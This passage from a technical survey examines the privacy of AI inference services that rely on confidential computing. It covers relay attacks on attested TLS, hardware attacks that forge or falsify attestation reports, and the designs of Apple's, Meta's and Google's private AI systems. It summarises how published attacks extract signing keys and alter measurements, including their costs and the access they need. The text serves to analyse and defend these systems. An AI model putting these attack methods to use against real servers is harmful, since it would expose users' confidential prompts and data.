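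Van Lare's design stops diversion only if whoever hands out the secret also checks which machine is asking. He argues that an impostor running identical software would never get the secret because it couldn't attest, but in a diversion the second machine is genuine and runs the approved image, so it passes attestation. A leaked shared secret would also let an attacker impersonate any of the machines, much like a leaked TLS key. The design doesn't suit phones, which usually aren't protected machines that can receive such a secret.

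### Meta's Private Processing

Meta built Private Processing so that WhatsApp users can have AI summarise messages without Meta reading them. It runs on AMD confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA H100 GPUs. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which the company updated in October 2026, a request travels as follows:

1. The phone gets an anonymous credential showing that it runs a genuine copy of WhatsApp.
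2. It connects to Meta through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's network address.
3. A load balancer that doesn't know who the user is chooses a protected machine.
4. The phone opens an RA-TLS session directly to that machine, appraises its evidence and compares the measurements with a public log, currently hosted by Cloudflare.
5. If everything passes, the phone sends the request.

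Google's phones rely on Google's verifier to appraise the evidence. WhatsApp appraises the evidence itself, which gives the user a stronger check but makes the quality of the channel binding more important.

The security firm Trail of Bits audited the system before Sardar's group published its results. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a fix in which Meta puts the client's random value from the TLS handshake into every attestation report, and recommends binding the evidence to the record of the handshake instead. Sardar classed the fix as the first of the seven methods, and the September draft lists Meta's updated specification under the sixth.

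Sardar's repeated claim that an extensive audit failed to discover the relay attacks seems too harsh. The full report, Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), has an appendix on physical attacks that lists extraction of an RA-TLS key as a threat scenario and recommends mitigations. The auditors recognized the danger of a leaked key, even if they did not model the protocol formally.

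Meta does not appear to have answered the relay finding directly. Its white paper requires that any attempt to break the confidentiality guarantee either stop data from being shared or become publicly discoverable. A successful relay would do neither, because the evidence is genuine and its measurements are in the public log. Meta also says that an attacker shouldn't be able to target a particular user, and the anonymous routing helps prevent this. An attacker with a stolen key and access to Meta's network could still read the requests that reached the substitute machine, but would have trouble choosing whose requests they were.

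### The dispute at the IETF

The IETF formed a working group called SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport) to standardise attested TLS. Sardar, who supported its creation, says it is the first IETF working group with formal analysis in its charter. He also says an area director told the group to exhaustively explore attestation during the handshake.

One proposal before the group, by Yaron Sheffer, Thomas Fossati and others, is a hybrid in which the server attests during the handshake and can do so again afterwards. This gives the client evidence before it sends anything, without waiting for another exchange. In their July slides, *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) list this proposal and another, called FACTS, as vulnerable. Sardar had co-authored a 2025 paper with Sheffer and Fossati on a different way to join attestation to TLS.

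Sardar and colleagues report that participants in the group have raised these objections to early attestation:

- A long-lived connection needs repeated attestation anyway, and a service that needs it only once can do it immediately after the handshake. The hybrid's supporters should therefore name a security property that late attestation lacks.
- Creating and checking signatures during the handshake takes time, which an attacker could exploit.
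- Evidence that covers no shared secret can't be tied to the encrypted channel.
- Nobody has explained how a client would learn which chip identifiers are legitimate.

This is one side's account of the debate. The first objection is the strongest, because a hybrid must include late attestation and so shares its drawbacks. The last objection applies equally to late attestation, which can tie the evidence to the right session but doesn't let the client determine which of two identical machines it has reached.

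### Two sufficient conditions

Qi Gu and colleagues, whose example of a stolen TLS key illustrated the need for channel binding, also offer a more general way to compare designs. They call the common outcome of these attacks endpoint-substitution relay. It happens when the client accepts an endpoint and sends it a secret request, and the attacker recovers that request. The attacker also forwards the request to the genuine service, so the user gets a normal answer.

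The attacker may need up to three resources:

- *T*, whatever passes the client's check of the service's identity, such as the private key for the service's certificate.
- *R*, access to a running protected machine that the client's policy accepts.
- *B*, a copy of the secret that lets the genuine machine receive data, such as the private key named in the evidence.

Either of two combinations is sufficient:

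T and R ⟹ the attack succeeds

T and B ⟹ the attack succeeds, even on ordinary hardware

The first covers diversion if the attacker can get the request out of the accepted machine. It also covers relays in which the evidence contains only a nonce, because the attacker can present a protected machine's evidence and receive the data on an ordinary machine. The second covers relays with a stolen key. Each combination has further conditions, such as the evidence still applying to the new connection. Gu and colleagues don't claim that these are the only ways to leak a prompt.

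In some designs, one theft gives the attacker both *T* and *B*, because the key that proves the service's identity is also the key in the evidence:

| Design | Secret the attacker must copy | Does the service's certificate key supply it? | How long the copy is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| RA-TLS with an ordinary certificate | The certificate's private key | Yes | Long-lived |
| Alibaba Cloud's confidential model service (CMaaS) | The node's negotiation key | No | Until the operator renews it |
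| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | The node's key for decrypting requests | No | Until the operator renews it |
| TLS+RA, the 2025 design that Sardar co-authored | The server's ephemeral key | No | One session |
| TLSLatch | The server's ephemeral key | No | One session |

Apple's design also requires the provider to authorise each machine, so an attacker can't just rent one with the right chip. Gu and colleagues note that this is a barrier only if the authorisation is hard to get for somebody who has already stolen the other credentials.

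### TLSLatch

TLSLatch is their own system. It ties evidence to a single TLS session without changes to the application, the TLS software or the certificates. One program runs inside the confidential virtual machine and another on the client:

1. The client starts a normal TLS handshake. Its TLSLatch program lets the first message through and holds back everything the client tries to send after it.
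2. The server replies with its ephemeral public value Y = g^y. The program on the server sees the reply and confirms that it came from a live connection on the same machine.
3. The server's hardware signs evidence containing H(role, group, Y), where the role is "server" and the group identifies the mathematical group in use.
4. The client's program computes the same hash from the Y that the client received, and checks the evidence.
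5. If the hashes match and the evidence passes, the program releases the held messages and steps aside. Otherwise it drops them.

In the toy example, the client received 21 from the attacker, but the genuine server would attest only a value it generated itself. The client would see the mismatch and send nothing, even if the attacker had stolen the service's certificate key.

This approach conflicts with the view of Sardar's group that evidence must cover a shared secret, because Y is public. Gu and colleagues rely instead on the attested software never signing a value that someone else supplied. If the server would sign any Y on request, the attacker could submit 21. TLSLatch's control interface therefore accepts no values from callers. The written security proof assumes this behaviour and also assumes that y never leaves protected memory. Including a shared secret in the evidence would require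 less trust in the server-side program, but the design would then need access to the TLS software's secrets.

The proof covers only full handshakes, so TLSLatch has to disable session resumption and the TLS feature that lets a client send data in its first message. It also doesn't repeat attestation on an open connection. TLSLatch doesn't stop an attacker who has both the service's credential and an accepted machine that leaks prompts.

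Gu and colleagues tested TLSLatch on a server with a Hygon processor, a Chinese chip with its own confidential virtual machines, using clients on Linux, Windows and macOS. For a 1-kilobyte request, TLSLatch added 2.9 to 5.8 milliseconds to ordinary TLS. On Linux the request took 6.09 milliseconds, compared with 6.10 for TLS+RA, which requires modified TLS software. Alibaba's system was faster for small requests because it reuses a key from an earlier exchange, but it encrypts the data a second time. For 64-megabyte transfers, TLSLatch was 44 to 82% faster than Alibaba's system and at most 4.6% slower than ordinary TLS.

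They also measured connections between two protected machines, which resemble the links between an AI provider's own servers. TNG in the table is an open-source gateway that wraps an application's TLS connection in a second, attested one.

| Scheme | 1 KB each way | 64 MB each way |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TLS | 2.19 ms | 193.56 ms |
| TLSLatch, only the server attested | 6.10 ms | 200.42 ms |
| TLSLatch, both sides attested | 8.88 ms | 207.93 ms |
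| TLS+RA, both sides attested | 10.33 ms | 206.05 ms |
| TNG with nested TLS, both sides attested | 30.80 ms | 322.28 ms |

These delays are negligible next to the seconds a large model may need to write an answer. The limit on new connections per second is a bigger problem, because the hardware takes about 3.4 milliseconds to sign each report. With 64 requests in progress, TLSLatch handled 271 a second and TLS+RA 291, while ordinary TLS handled about 3,075. Servers that keep their connections open would rarely reach this limit, but a front end that accepts a new connection for every prompt could. AMD and Intel processors may sign at different speeds.

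A batch mode avoids most of the slowdown by covering many connections with one report. It reached 2,894 requests a second, 94% of the speed of ordinary TLS. But it doesn't hold data back until the connection is verified. With a report every five seconds, the client took about 4.5 seconds on average to learn whether its oldest connection had been genuine. An attacker would have read the prompt by then, so the batch mode can reveal a substitution but not prevent it.

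## Attacks on the hardware that signs the evidence

Every check a verifier makes depends on the assumption that only a genuine, intact chip can sign a valid report, and research on relay attacks relies on it too. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers showed that this assumption can fail on AMD and Intel servers, in one case with about $10 of equipment.

An attacker who buys a server and extracts its signing key can write a report on an ordinary computer, fill in the approved measurement, the latest security version and the client's fresh nonce, and sign it. Because the key is genuine, the certificate chain leads to the manufacturer and the report passes every check while the computer runs a program that copies prompts. A key broker that accepted the report would release a model's weights to that computer. The manufacturer can revoke the key, but only after someone discovers the extraction.

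An attacker can also corrupt the data that the chip signs without extracting the key. The report then has a valid signature but a false measurement. This attack works only on the machine the attacker has tampered with, whereas a stolen key can be used anywhere.

### False measurements with genuine signatures

BadRAM, published in December 2024, is an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP. Each memory module has a small chip that stores its specifications, including its size. The researchers changed the stored size to twice the real one, so the processor used extra addresses that led to the same memory as existing ones. The hypervisor could not access a virtual machine's protected memory through its proper address, but it could through the duplicate. The researchers used the duplicates to break SEV-SNP's attestation completely. De Meulemeester and Wilke (2025), in *BadRAM*, put the cost at about $10 and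 say the attacker needs access to the module only once.

AMD responded to BadRAM with a check for duplicate addresses, which Intel's TDX and its server version of SGX already had. Four of the six BadRAM researchers then built Battering RAM, a $50 device that sits between a DDR4 memory module and the motherboard and creates the duplicates after the check has finished. According to the abstract of their talk, reproduced by cysecstream (2026), the device bypassed attestation on fully updated AMD systems and extracted the key that attestation on Intel's SGX depends on.

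The *FABRICKED* attack needs no physical access. AMD treats the motherboard's start-up firmware as untrusted, since the cloud operator may supply it. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) altered this firmware to leave certain routing settings unlocked. The hypervisor could then misdirect the data that AMD's security processor writes when it sets up the table protecting guests' memory. The set-up finished without an error, but the table in memory still held whatever the hypervisor had put there.

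The hypervisor could use its control of the table to overwrite a virtual machine's stored measurement. Schlüter and colleagues saved the measurement of an approved image, started an altered image, and replaced its measurement with the saved one. In every attempt, the chip then signed a report that listed the approved measurement for the altered image.

Researchers also switched on debug mode after a virtual machine had passed attestation, which should be impossible by then. Over 1,006 trials, the switch took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds, and the virtual machine couldn't detect it. The hypervisor could then read and change all of the virtual machine's memory.

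Google's front end runs on AMD processors, so on an unpatched server, an administrator who controlled the host software and could replace the motherboard's firmware might reach the user data that Anderson and colleagues considered safe. Nobody has demonstrated this against Google. Schlüter and colleagues tested one Zen 5 server of their own rather than rented machines, partly because cloud providers restrict firmware changes.

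### Keys read from memory traffic

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. For a given key K, the encrypted form of a piece of data depends only on the data and its address:

ciphertext = E(K, address, data)

Writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext, so someone who can watch the traffic between processor and memory can recognise repeated values without decrypting them.

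This can be enough to recover a signing key. To sign a report, the software uses a secret random number a few bits at a time, and each group of bits determines which entry it reads from a table of precomputed values. If it uses four bits at a time, the table has 16 entries. An observer who has matched each entry to its ciphertext learns four bits from each read, and so learns a 256-bit number in 64 reads. Anyone with that number and the finished signature can calculate the private key.

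The WireTap researchers, at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted the attestation key from Intel servers with DDR4 memory. Briefly's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the extraction took about 45 minutes and required physical access to the server and a device built from second-hand parts for under $1,000. The researchers then used forged reports to obtain the keys that protect customers' data on the Phala and Secret networks, which let them decrypt data across each network.

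*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to the newer DDR5 memory. The paper reports that its setup again cost under $1,000, using tweezers and simple soldering irons, whereas earlier work put the cost of watching memory traffic at around $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. Using information from a single signing operation, the researchers extracted the key that certifies Intel's attestation keys from a server whose status was fully up to date. With that key, they could sign SGX or TDX reports for software running without any protection.

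On an AMD Zen 5 server, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys that belonged to a program inside a confidential virtual machine, but not AMD's attestation key. AMD signs reports in a separate security processor, while Intel's signing software keeps its keys in ordinary memory. The AMD result is still serious for an AI service, because a relay attacker needs the server's TLS key, and that is the kind of key they extracted.

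### GPU evidence from another computer

Chuang and colleagues also showed that a forged CPU report can undermine GPU attestation. They ran a language-model front end without any protection and passed NVIDIA's attestation using evidence from a GPU in a different computer. They didn't have to extract a key from the GPU or forge its evidence.

The defences that tie a GPU's evidence to the CPU's report work only if that report can be trusted. Someone who can forge the report can include the approved measurement and the hash of any GPU's evidence. The other teams focused on the CPU, but any attack that falsifies its measurement should break the link to the GPU's evidence in the same way.

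### A root secret that software can extract

The damage from a stolen AMD key should end with the next firmware update, when the chip moves to a new key. A secret burned into the chip, the root seed, goes through a chain of hashes, and the number of hashes depends on the security version v:

seed(v) = H(H(… H(root seed) …)), with H applied 255 − v times

Deriving the seed for firmware version 10 takes 245 hashes, and deriving the one for version 11 takes 244. Anyone who has the version 11 seed can hash it once more to get the version 10 seed, but nobody can reverse the hash to get the version 11 seed from the version 10 seed. An attacker who breaks old firmware should therefore be unable to sign as new firmware.

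The root seed itself gives access to every version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it from an EPYC Milan processor, the first generation with SEV-SNP, using only software. They first exploited a flaw in the chip's built-in start-up code to run their own program on the security processor. They then exploited a gap in AMD's protection of the seed, which blocked software from reading it but not from altering the part of the chip that stores it.

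Researchers extracted such seeds in 2021 by disturbing the chip's power supply, which normally requires opening the server. Shen and Qin's attacker needs full control of the host and its stored firmware, which an administrator can reach through the server's remote-management controller.

Requiring a minimum firmware version does not protect a verifier from this attack, because the attacker can sign a report with any version number. The verifier can instead refuse all Milan processors or accept only those whose history it trusts.

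| Attack | Processors | Access and equipment | Effect on attestation | Manufacturer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | AMD SEV-SNP | One-time access to a memory module, about $10 | False measurements | New check for duplicate addresses |
| Battering RAM | Intel server SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Device on the memory connection, $50 | Intel key extracted, AMD attestation bypassed | Out of scope |
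| WireTap | Intel server SGX with DDR4 | Device on the memory connection, under $1,000 | Attestation key extracted | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Device on the memory connection, under $1,000, and control of the operating system | Intel key extracted, GPU evidence reused | Out of scope |
| Fabricked | AMD SEV-SNP, tested on Zen 5 | Control of the hypervisor and motherboard firmware | False measurements, debug mode after attestation | Fixed firmware |
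| Milan root seed | AMD EPYC Milan | Control of the host and its stored firmware | Reports forged for any version | Security bulletin on the first step |

### What the manufacturers promise

Intel and AMD both treat attacks that need a device on the memory connection as out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists several generations of Xeon processors that the research concerns and says the findings don't change the company's position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation for that reason. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which appears to answer Battering RAM, takes the same position.

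AMD did act on BadRAM, although the published attack involved physically handling a memory module. Shen and Qin point out that software alone can sometimes carry out attacks of this kind, which puts them among the attacks AMD promises to protect against. Whether AMD's promise covers an attack therefore depends on how the attacker gets in and has little to do with the damage done.

Manufacturers openly exclude physical attacks, and Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, notes that threat models for confidential computing have always done so. But customers often hear a broader promise. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the purpose of TEEs as separating the company that runs the chip from the one that secures it. A customer who takes this literally expects protection from the company that runs the chip, whose staff can open the server.

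Chuang and colleagues make this their main argument. Many services, especially blockchain services, let anyone contribute a server from any location if it passes attestation. The people running these servers have physical access to them, so the manufacturers' exclusion removes the protection the services were relying on. The argument applies equally to a marketplace where strangers rent out GPUs for AI models, but it is much weaker for a large cloud company with guarded buildings.

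A lasting fix would need new hardware. Intel's older SGX for personal computers included a value in the encryption that changed with every write, so writing the same data twice gave different ciphertexts. Intel dropped this on servers to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Chuang and colleagues report Intel's position that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption on existing processors. De Meulemeester and Wilke suggest building the memory into the processor's package, but this limits the memory's size and makes it inflexible.

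### Why severity scores are low

Sardar and colleagues list severity scores of 5.3 out of 10 for BadRAM and 5.9 for Fabricked, but none for WireTap or TEE.fail. A flaw normally gets a score when it enters the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and attacks that a manufacturer doesn't promise to prevent may never enter it. A security team that orders its work by score would rank a key-theft attack that affects most current Intel servers last, or leave it out.

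Fabricked has a low score for a different reason. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the ratings behind its score of 5.9, which is lower because the attacker needs local access and high privileges. This makes sense for an ordinary server, where an administrator can already read everything. But confidential computing is meant to keep the administrator out, and an administrator who attacks the system already has those privileges.

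AMD also rates the effect on confidentiality as none and counts only a loss of integrity. This is hard to reconcile with the experiment in which Schlüter and colleagues switched on debug mode and could then read a virtual machine's memory.

The score also doesn't account for how widely a service trusts the affected chips. A stolen Intel key does little harm to a service that accepts only a fixed list of its own machines, but it can defeat attestation for a service that accepts every genuine chip. For a large cloud company, Fabricked may have been the more urgent problem, because an insider could have attempted it without physical access to the servers.

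Fabricked at least has a fix. AMD describes it as affecting some Zen 5 products, but lists fixed firmware for four series of server processors, including the older EPYC 7003 (Milan). The fix protects a customer only if the verifier raises the minimum security version it accepts, since a hostile host could otherwise keep the old firmware. On Milan, even that isn't enough, because Shen and Qin's attack allows a forged report to show the fixed version.

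### Guarded buildings and named owners

Locks, guards and cameras defend against WireTap and TEE.fail, which require attaching a device to the server. They do nothing against Fabricked or the extraction from Milan, which an operator's administrator could carry out remotely. They also don't protect a server before delivery, when somebody in the supply chain might extract its key and keep it for later. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) recommends resetting the platform's keys when a machine arrives, which Intel's hardware allows.

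A guarded building protects the client only if the evidence comes from a machine inside it. An ordinary attestation report doesn't show where the machine is, so an attacker can present a forged report from a server at home without entering the building. The client needs proof that the chip belongs to a particular organisation.

Several schemes provide this proof:

- AMD can certify a signing key for a cloud provider in place of the chip's own key. Only AMD's processors support it, and AMD appears to offer it only to cloud providers.
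- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let any owner sign a statement about a machine's identifier, but they cover only Intel's processors.
- Data Center Execution Assurance links the evidence to a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. Its authors measured about 550 milliseconds for a signed statement from a physical TPM and 300 from a virtual one.
- The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared public registry of chips and their locations. Members may have to inspect a machine in person, and a majority must approve each entry.

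### How TEE Anchor works

TEE Anchor resembles Intel's scheme but also works with AMD's and Arm's processors. The organisation registers each machine once:

1. An administrator takes the machine's attestation report or its manufacturer's certificate, verifies it against the manufacturer's root, and reads the chip's unique identifier from it.
2. The organisation puts the identifier and the type of TEE into a certificate and signs it with a key that leads to the organisation's own root.
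3. It publishes the certificate chain.

A verifier that wants to check a machine then does the following:

1. It appraises the evidence in the usual way and stops if anything fails.
2. It follows the organisation's certificate chain to the organisation's root, and can also check a list of certificates that the organisation has revoked.
3. It compares the chip identifier in the organisation's certificate with the one in the manufacturer's evidence, and accepts the machine only if they match.

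Suppose the organisation owns chip A and the attacker has extracted the key from chip B. The attacker can copy the organisation's certificate for chip A, which is public, but the identifiers won't match because the manufacturer certified the stolen key for chip B. The organisation has issued no certificate for chip B.

On AMD's processors, the attestation report contains the chip's identifier, but someone with a stolen key can write chip A's identifier into a forged report. Comparing identifiers is therefore safe only if the verifier also confirms that the reported identifier matches AMD's certificate for the key.

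Sakurai ties the certificate to the chip's identifier so that the organisation doesn't have to issue a new certificate each time a firmware update changes the signing key. The organisation can revoke its own certificate as soon as it sells a machine or suspects a theft, without waiting for Intel or AMD.

The prototype added about 5.2 milliseconds to verification on Intel TDX, or 36% of the ordinary verification time. On SGX, with Microsoft's remote service as the verifier, it added 5.5 milliseconds, or 4.5%. Registering a machine took between 5.7 and 7.1 milliseconds. These are averages of at least 200 runs and exclude the time taken to produce the evidence and send it over the network. Sakurai tested Arm's version only in an emulator because no suitable hardware was available. The added running time is negligible, and most of the work will be in keeping an accurate inventory of machines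 and protecting the organisation's root key.

Sakurai assumes that attackers can't reach the organisation's machines, and that a program's private keys leak only through physical attacks. Under the second assumption, TEE Anchor also mitigates diversion and relay attacks on attested TLS, because connections can end only at guarded machines and keys can't leave them. That assumption is too optimistic for relay attacks, since a bug in the model server or a weak random number can also expose a key. The attacker could then relay genuine evidence from a machine that the organisation owns.

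### Whether this returns trust to the operator

With TEE Anchor, the client has to trust the organisation to guard its buildings, keep an honest inventory and stop its own staff from attaching devices to servers. Sakurai acknowledges this reliance on physical security. The client doesn't have to take the organisation's word for the software, because the verifier still checks the measurement against the manufacturer's root. The certificate doesn't prove where a machine is, so TEE Anchor would accept a server in an attacker's workshop if the organisation had certified it, by mistake or on purpose.

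How much hardware attacks matter depends on who certifies the chips. If a small AI company rents servers from a large cloud provider and the provider certifies the chips, the company controls the software but can't open the machines. The provider can open them but gains little from reading that company's prompts, and an attack on the hardware would need the provider's help or a failure of its security. This division of control gives a client much more assurance than a marketplace host's unsupported report.

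When one company owns the building, runs the service and signs the certificates, a proof of ownership protects against strangers with stolen keys but not against the company itself. Google's phones are already in roughly this position, since they rely on Google to decide which machines are genuine. A client who distrusts the operator needs someone else to confirm where the machine is and who can reach it, which the Proof of Cloud Alliance tries to do through inspections. These are slow and expensive compared with a 5-millisecond check, and an inspector can only confirm what was in the server on the day of the visit.

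## What outsiders can check: published software, logs and audits

A matching measurement shows a user that a provider is running the program it approved, but that program could still copy every prompt to a file. The match reassures the user only if someone independent of the provider has examined the program that was measured and is free to report what they found.

An independent researcher has to connect the source code to the program built from it, and that program to the server running it. A reproducible build makes the first connection, and attestation makes the second.

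If the provider releases the program but not its source, the researcher can still check everything after the build, but she has to work out what the program does from its machine code, which is slow and makes it easier to miss something. If the provider releases only hashes, she has no code to read.

### How a transparency log works

A provider could also give researchers a harmless program and quietly approve a second one that copies prompts. A **transparency log** is a public list of approved software. The provider can add entries, but nobody can remove or change one unnoticed. If the client refuses any server whose measurement is missing from the log, the provider can't use the second program without leaving a permanent public record of it.

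Logs of this kind usually store their entries in a tree of hashes. The toy hash from the measured boot example can illustrate this. It combines two numbers by computing 31 × left + right and keeping the remainder after division by 997. Suppose four releases have the hashes 412, 385, 751 and 268. The first pair combines to 196 and the second to 618, and these two combine to 712. This final number is the root, which the log's operator signs and publishes.

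A phone can check that the third release is in the log without downloading the log. The operator sends it 268 and 196. The phone combines 751 with 268 to get 618, combines 196 with 618 to get 712, and compares the result with the signed root. For a log with a million entries, the phone needs only 20 hashes.

If the operator later replaces the second entry with 612, the root becomes 770, and anyone who kept the old root, 712, can see that something changed. If the operator instead adds two new releases with the hashes 90 and 527, those combine to 326, and the new root is 464, the combination of 712 and 326. An auditor who kept 712 needs only 326 to recompute 464 and confirm that the first four entries are still the same.

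The operator can still cheat by keeping two logs, showing one to researchers and another, with an extra entry, to a single targeted user. Each log passes every check by itself. Independent parties can guard against this by comparing the roots they have seen, or by adding their own signatures to a root before clients accept it. The log also makes a bad release discoverable but doesn't prevent it, so somebody still has to check the entries.

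### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple designed its 2024 system so that the user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose attested measurements match a release in a public log. The servers, which Apple calls nodes, use Apple's own processors. Each has a Secure Enclave, the separate security processor also found in iPhones, and runs a cut-down operating system based on iOS and macOS.

Secure boot and code signing control what a node can run. Apple signs a list of permitted code, called a trust cache, and approves it for one specific node. The Secure Enclave loads the list, and nobody can extend it while the node is running. The node also can't generate new executable code at runtime, a technique that many AI systems use for speed and attackers often exploit. The model's files have the same kind of integrity protection.

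Apple left remote shells and debugging tools out of the node's software, which also has no general-purpose logging. Only a fixed set of reviewed logs and measurements can leave the node. At each restart, the Secure Enclave generates a new random key for the data disk, so anything written to the disk before the restart becomes unreadable.

A request goes through these steps:

1. The phone contacts Apple through a relay run by another company, which hides its network address. It authorises the request with a single-use token based on blind signatures, like the ones that Google's phones use.
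2. A load balancer, which sees only what it needs to find the right model, returns a small set of nodes that are probably free.
3. The phone checks each node's certificate and evidence, and compares the measurements with the public log.
4. It encrypts the request and makes the key available only to the nodes that passed.
5. A node decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the user's data.

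The load balancer and the other servers on the route never hold a key that can decrypt the request. Google's phones check the front end and rely on it to check the rest, whereas Apple's phones check the machines that will read the prompt.

Apple also promised to publish the software image of every production build, including the operating system, and to release the boot loader and the Secure Enclave's firmware without encryption. Researchers can run a slightly modified version of the node's software on a Mac, and Apple pays rewards for important findings. Apple publishes only part of the security-critical source code, so researchers have to study most of the system as machine code.

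Apple logs each release before it serves users, but may publish the image up to 90 days later, or when the related software updates come out if that is sooner. Until then, phones can send prompts to software that no outsider has been able to inspect. Because Apple can't later hide a logged release, the rule deters it from logging a harmful build, but such a build could still run for a while. Apple could make phones wait until researchers had the image, but this would also delay urgent security fixes.

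### Who controls the keys

The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed Apple's announcement within days, before Apple had released any code. Its review, *PCC*, praises the design but objects that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys.

Outsiders can't tell from a software log whether a key is inside a real chip. Apple could cheat by generating a key pair on an ordinary computer, certifying the public key as belonging to a genuine node, and writing evidence that contains the measurement of a harmless release. The phone would find that measurement in the log and send the prompt. Auditors would find nothing wrong with the log, because the program that read the prompt was never in it.

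Apple's defence is the way it issues certificates. At the factory, it takes high-resolution images of a server's components before sealing the server and activating a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several teams check it again using independent sources of data, with an outside observer present. Apple certifies the server's key only after these checks. An outside auditor has also reported on the provisioning process. These controls make it hard for a small group of employees to certify a fake server. The objection still applies to Apple's own servers, because the observer would be the main obstacle if the company as a whole decided to certify a fake one.

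Trail of Bits also doubts Apple's claim that statistical auditing of node selection would expose an attacker who controlled both the load balancer and a compromised node. It argues that such an attacker should be able to fake the statistics unless the auditors take their measurements from the network itself.

### Apple's software in Google's data centres

Apple announced on 8 June 2026 that some of this work would move to Google Cloud (MacRumors, *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers*, 2026). NVIDIA has confirmed that its GPUs now run inference for Apple's system. On 11 June, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) described the serving platform as a joint project of Google and Apple.

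Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes measures that partly answer the objection about keys. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, Apple bases the software attestation on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. The servers in Google's buildings have Google's Titan security chip as well as Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs, so an attacker with a stolen Intel key, like the one the TEE.fail researchers extracted, should fail the second check. For these components, those servers depend less on a single company's key than Apple's own servers do.

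Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the fleet, to reduce the risk of supply-chain tampering. The ledger partly overlaps with TEE Anchor, since a genuine chip bought privately wouldn't be on the list. Both measures concern the hardware, but Apple alone still decides which software its phones accept, so outsiders need to see that software.

Apple has promised the same access as before, with published binaries, research tools and access to live nodes in a research mode through its reward programme. In June it said that the Google Cloud version would move gradually towards the full set of protections during a summer preview, but didn't list those still missing. It planned to publish an updated security guide and details of the research programme later in the year.

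### Google's list of hashes

Google released much less with Private AI Compute in November 2025. Its public ledger, which Google describes as a first step, holds the hash of each server program. Pixel owners can also see in their phone's network log when the phone used the service. Neither the ledger nor the log helps a researcher find out what the software does with a prompt.

| | Apple's own servers | Private AI Compute, November 2025 |
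|---|---|---|
| What the company publishes | Measurements, program images and some source code | Hashes of the server programs |
| Who can inspect the programs | Any researcher | Google and auditors it admits |
| Who appraises a server's evidence | The user's device | Borg Prime |
| What the device checks before sending | Evidence and log entry of the nodes that will read the prompt | Whether the front end controls a known key |
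| Who vouches for the hardware | Apple | AMD for the processors, Google for the TPUs |

The ledger limits Google a little, because anyone who later obtained one of the server programs, for example through a leak or a court case, could hash it and see whether Google had listed it. But phones don't consult the ledger, so a server running an unlisted program could still receive prompts if Borg Prime approved it.

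### What NCC Group examined

For anything beyond hashes, users depended on the audit. NCC Group gives the total effort as 100 person-days by ten consultants. Anderson and colleagues break it down:

| Work | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Review of the overall architecture | 21 |
| Oak session library, and attestation between the servers | 20 |
| Front-end code, relay, transparency log, crash dumps and outbound connections | 44 |
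| Writing the public summary | 15 |

The detailed review took 64 days. The auditors' scope excluded the phone apps, the implementation of ALTS and the AMD-based platform that isolates the front end. They reviewed the architecture of the TPU platform, where the model reads the prompt, but didn't examine that platform in detail.

They reported 11 findings and rated three as medium risk, four as low and four as informational. Two of the medium findings are ways an attacker could exhaust a server's memory, including the flood of attestation data described earlier. They rated these two attacks as medium risk in the report's table of findings but as low risk in its summary.

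The third medium-severity finding is a timing attack on users' anonymity. A blinded token hides which phone it belongs to, but not when the phone collected it from the issuance server. If only one phone contacted the issuance server in a given second, and one prompt reached the front end just after, anyone who could see both records would know whose prompt it was. Unusual habits, such as uploading large documents or always sending two requests together, make the matching easier.

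The auditors considered this attack hard to carry out, since the service has many users and the attacker needs a privileged position in the network. They still called it the most prominent risk to privacy, because a lone insider could attempt it and probably nobody would notice. Google replied that the volume of traffic hides individual users, and the auditors understood that Google was working on a further defence. Inspecting the server programs would not reveal this attack, because the attacker needs only the arrival times.

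Two smaller observations are that a network eavesdropper can read the Oak protocol's attestation messages, which are unencrypted, and see the length of Oak and ALTS messages, which aren't padded. A low-risk finding was that Oak doesn't record and verify a complete transcript of its own messages, which could allow protocol attacks. Google was designing a fix.

### Where the auditors relied on Google

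Anderson and colleagues disclose what they had to take on trust. To check that a crashed program doesn't save its memory to disk, they watched Google staff crash three programs over a shared screen, because the auditors lacked permission to do it themselves. No memory dump appeared, but the crash tool displayed the programs' error output, which could include user data if a program wrote some there. Google says its software removes any variable text from such output whenever the program is handling user data.

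The auditors also looked at more than 370 internal services that the three main programs may contact. They found few that obviously affected privacy, but describe the review as light-touch. Some links to the services' definitions returned nothing. Others returned several results, and the auditors picked the most likely one. The limits on these connections help prevent accidents, but a malicious program could ignore them.

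The most relevant part for other outsiders is the review of T-Log, the transparency log that Google keeps for its software supply chain. In 2025, only Google and auditors to whom it gave internal access could use the log to check whether someone had tampered with the system. The auditors found several gaps in the procedure:

- Google's instructions didn't explain how to tell whether a signing key was the right one, so the check would also have passed with an attacker's key.
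- The example data skipped the step that confirms an entry is in Rekor, a separate public log.
- Some programs may depend on configuration files that affect security but that the log doesn't cover.
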